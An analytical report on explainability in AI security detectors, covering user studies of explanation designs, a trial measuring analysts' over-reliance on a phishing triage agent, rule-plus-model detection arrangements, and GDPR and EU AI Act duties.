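Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI system's recommendation. One was a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the recommendation, such as a different source address. The study had only 24 participants, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation.

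| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Stated trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Written reasons produced the fastest decisions, but Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted the reasons uncritically. Counterfactuals led to more accurate decisions than written reasons alone but took more time and effort. The difference in accuracy between the two best designs was not statistically significant.

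The experiment had no group without explanations, so it shows only that some designs worked better than others. The last column is labelled "trust calibration", but the figures are average scores on a trust questionnaire. Well-calibrated users trust a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, so measuring calibration requires knowing how people respond to the system's mistakes. The study doesn't report how often the recommendations were wrong. Rajhans works for a security vendor, Palo Alto Networks, and describes the design advice as preliminary.

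A larger experiment at Microsoft did measure responses to mistakes. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a test of the company's AI agent, which assesses emails that employees have reported as possible phishing. The trial randomly assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups. The first group saw the agent's verdicts with brief reasons, and the second worked without the agent. The third received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected phishing first, but didn't know that an agent was involved.

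Each analyst classified a queue of 25 emails. The agent had made no errors on the original sample, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible reasons to them. Every queue contained one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. The table shows how often analysts were right.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Without the agent | With verdicts and reasons |
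|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | correct | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious | wrong | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless | correct | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless | wrong | 52% | 46% |

Only the differences in the second and third rows are statistically significant. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, the share of analysts who missed it rose from 17% to 46%. This is strong evidence that analysts relied too much on the agent, even though the instructions had told them how often each kind of verdict was correct.

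The agent was still useful overall. Each queue held five malicious and 20 harmless emails, so these rates imply that analysts caught about 4.1 malicious emails with or without the agent, while their false alarms fell from about 7.1 per queue to 3.2. With the agent, analysts were slightly more likely to catch the malicious emails it judged correctly but much less likely to catch the one it wrongly cleared, and these effects roughly cancelled out. With a less accurate agent, analysts could have caught fewer malicious emails than they did alone.

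Bono reports a much larger benefit, with analysts finding up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts never see the emails it clears. If the agent's precision and detection rate are both 80% and a fifth of the emails are malicious, the figure falls to 3.1 times. Comparing the two groups that received the emails in the agent's order suggests that the verdicts and reasons account for only 13% to 22% of the gain, depending on the scenario, and that the rest comes from having fewer emails to read.

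Bono argues that reviewing the cleared emails offers little protection because analysts tend to agree with the agent. But analysts who saw its wrong verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails it had cleared, and nobody would catch those emails if the software closed the reports automatically. Whether finding them justifies the extra work depends on how many there are. The trial also can't show whether the written reasons increased over-reliance, because no group saw the verdicts without the reasons.

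### Combining readable rules with black boxes

An organisation can use rules alongside a black-box model. Ten of the 18 practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues used rules and machine learning together. One researcher estimated that rules handled over 90% of detection in industry and models handled the rest. How much malware the two catch together depends on how they are connected.

In one arrangement, a readable rule blocks the clear cases and the black box examines everything else. In another, the black box flags files but an alert reaches an analyst only if a readable rule confirms it. The example below applies both to the earlier stream of a million files, 1,000 of them malicious, with these invented figures:

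- The black box flags 950 malicious and 999 harmless files.
- The rules flag 600 malicious and 100 harmless files.
- Both flag the same 590 malicious and 20 harmless files.
- Analysts wrongly dismiss 12% of the malicious files they review, the same share as in the Microsoft trial when the agent's verdict was right.
- Files that the rules block automatically never reach an analyst.

| Arrangement | Malicious files flagged | False alarms | Alerts to review | Malicious files stopped |
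|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box alone | 950 | 999 | 1,949 | 836 |
| Rules block, black box checks the rest | 960 | 1,079 | 1,339 | 917 |
| Black box flags, rules must confirm | 590 | 20 | 610 | 519 |

Letting the rules block files stops 81 more malicious files, although only ten more are flagged. Most of this improvement comes from files that analysts would otherwise have dismissed by mistake. At five minutes per alert, the analysts' work falls from about 162 hours to 112. However, the rules also block 100 harmless files without anyone checking them.

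Requiring the rules to confirm each alert reduces the work to about 51 hours but lets through 360 malicious files that the black box had flagged. It also means an attacker has to evade only the rules, which several practitioners considered easier than evading a model. A safer option is to use the rules to order the queue, so that analysts review the 610 confirmed alerts, about 97% of them correct, before the other 1,339.

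The overlap between the two detectors' errors matters most. If their errors were independent, the rules would catch 30 (60%) of the 50 malicious files that the black box misses. The example assumes they catch only ten, because a file that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. A team can measure the overlap on its own labelled data before choosing an arrangement.

Combining rules with a black-box detector also affects explanations. When a rule blocks a file, that rule is the actual reason for the block. When a rule confirms the black box's alert, it gives the analyst a readable reason to investigate but doesn't explain why the black box flagged the file.

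### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Quarantining an email attachment will rarely have such effects, but freezing someone's bank account could. This protection applies only to individuals, so a company cannot rely on it when a scanner blocks its software.

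Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. The regulation's preamble lists monitoring for fraud and tax evasion among the purposes a law may authorise. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, present their view and contest the outcome. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle people to meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

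Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice clarify these duties. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's fraud score that a shop's staff almost always follow. Adding a person who merely approves the score might therefore not take the decision outside Article 22.

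The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (2025) concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company can produce this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, for a black box, so the GDPR doesn't require an interpretable model. However, an explanation with low fidelity might not describe what the system "actually applied".

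In fraud detection, a counterfactual explanation can show a criminal what to change next time. The court ruled that companies cannot withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Article 23 also allows national laws to restrict access rights where necessary to prevent or investigate crime.

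### Security tools under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its main transparency and oversight duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and many security detectors fall outside that class. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but excludes systems used to detect financial fraud from that entry. It also lists safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks, but its preamble says components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components.

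A tool's classification under the Act can depend on its purpose. Software that looks for malware on a power company's computers would normally not be high-risk, but software that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour could be, under the Act's entry on employment. Some police uses are also high-risk.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to come with instructions that describe their accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee and override them and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Microsoft trial suggests that telling people the error rates may not be enough to prevent this over-reliance. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role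 and the main elements of the decision. None of these articles requires a model that people can read directly.

Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as employment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety rules. The Act's separate transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic media do not cover a detector that only scores files or payments.

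### Explanations as evidence

Organisations may also need to defend a detector's output in an investigation or in court. Vela and Pellicer propose that explanations for this purpose be faithful to the model, reproducible and understandable to people without a background in machine learning. Their system keeps the original network recordings unchanged, trains on synthetic copies and logs every processing step so that another investigator can repeat the analysis. Training on synthetic data lowered the average F1 only from 0.97 to 0.96.

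They argue that SHAP meets all three requirements, but this is their own assessment, not evidence of what courts accept. Their main tests use CICIDS2017, in which details of the recording process can reveal the label. An expert witness could reproduce a SHAP explanation exactly and show that it was faithful to the model, yet the features it highlighted might identify the laboratory's attack tool rather than a real sign of intrusion. The witness would still need separate evidence from the network that an attack had occurred.
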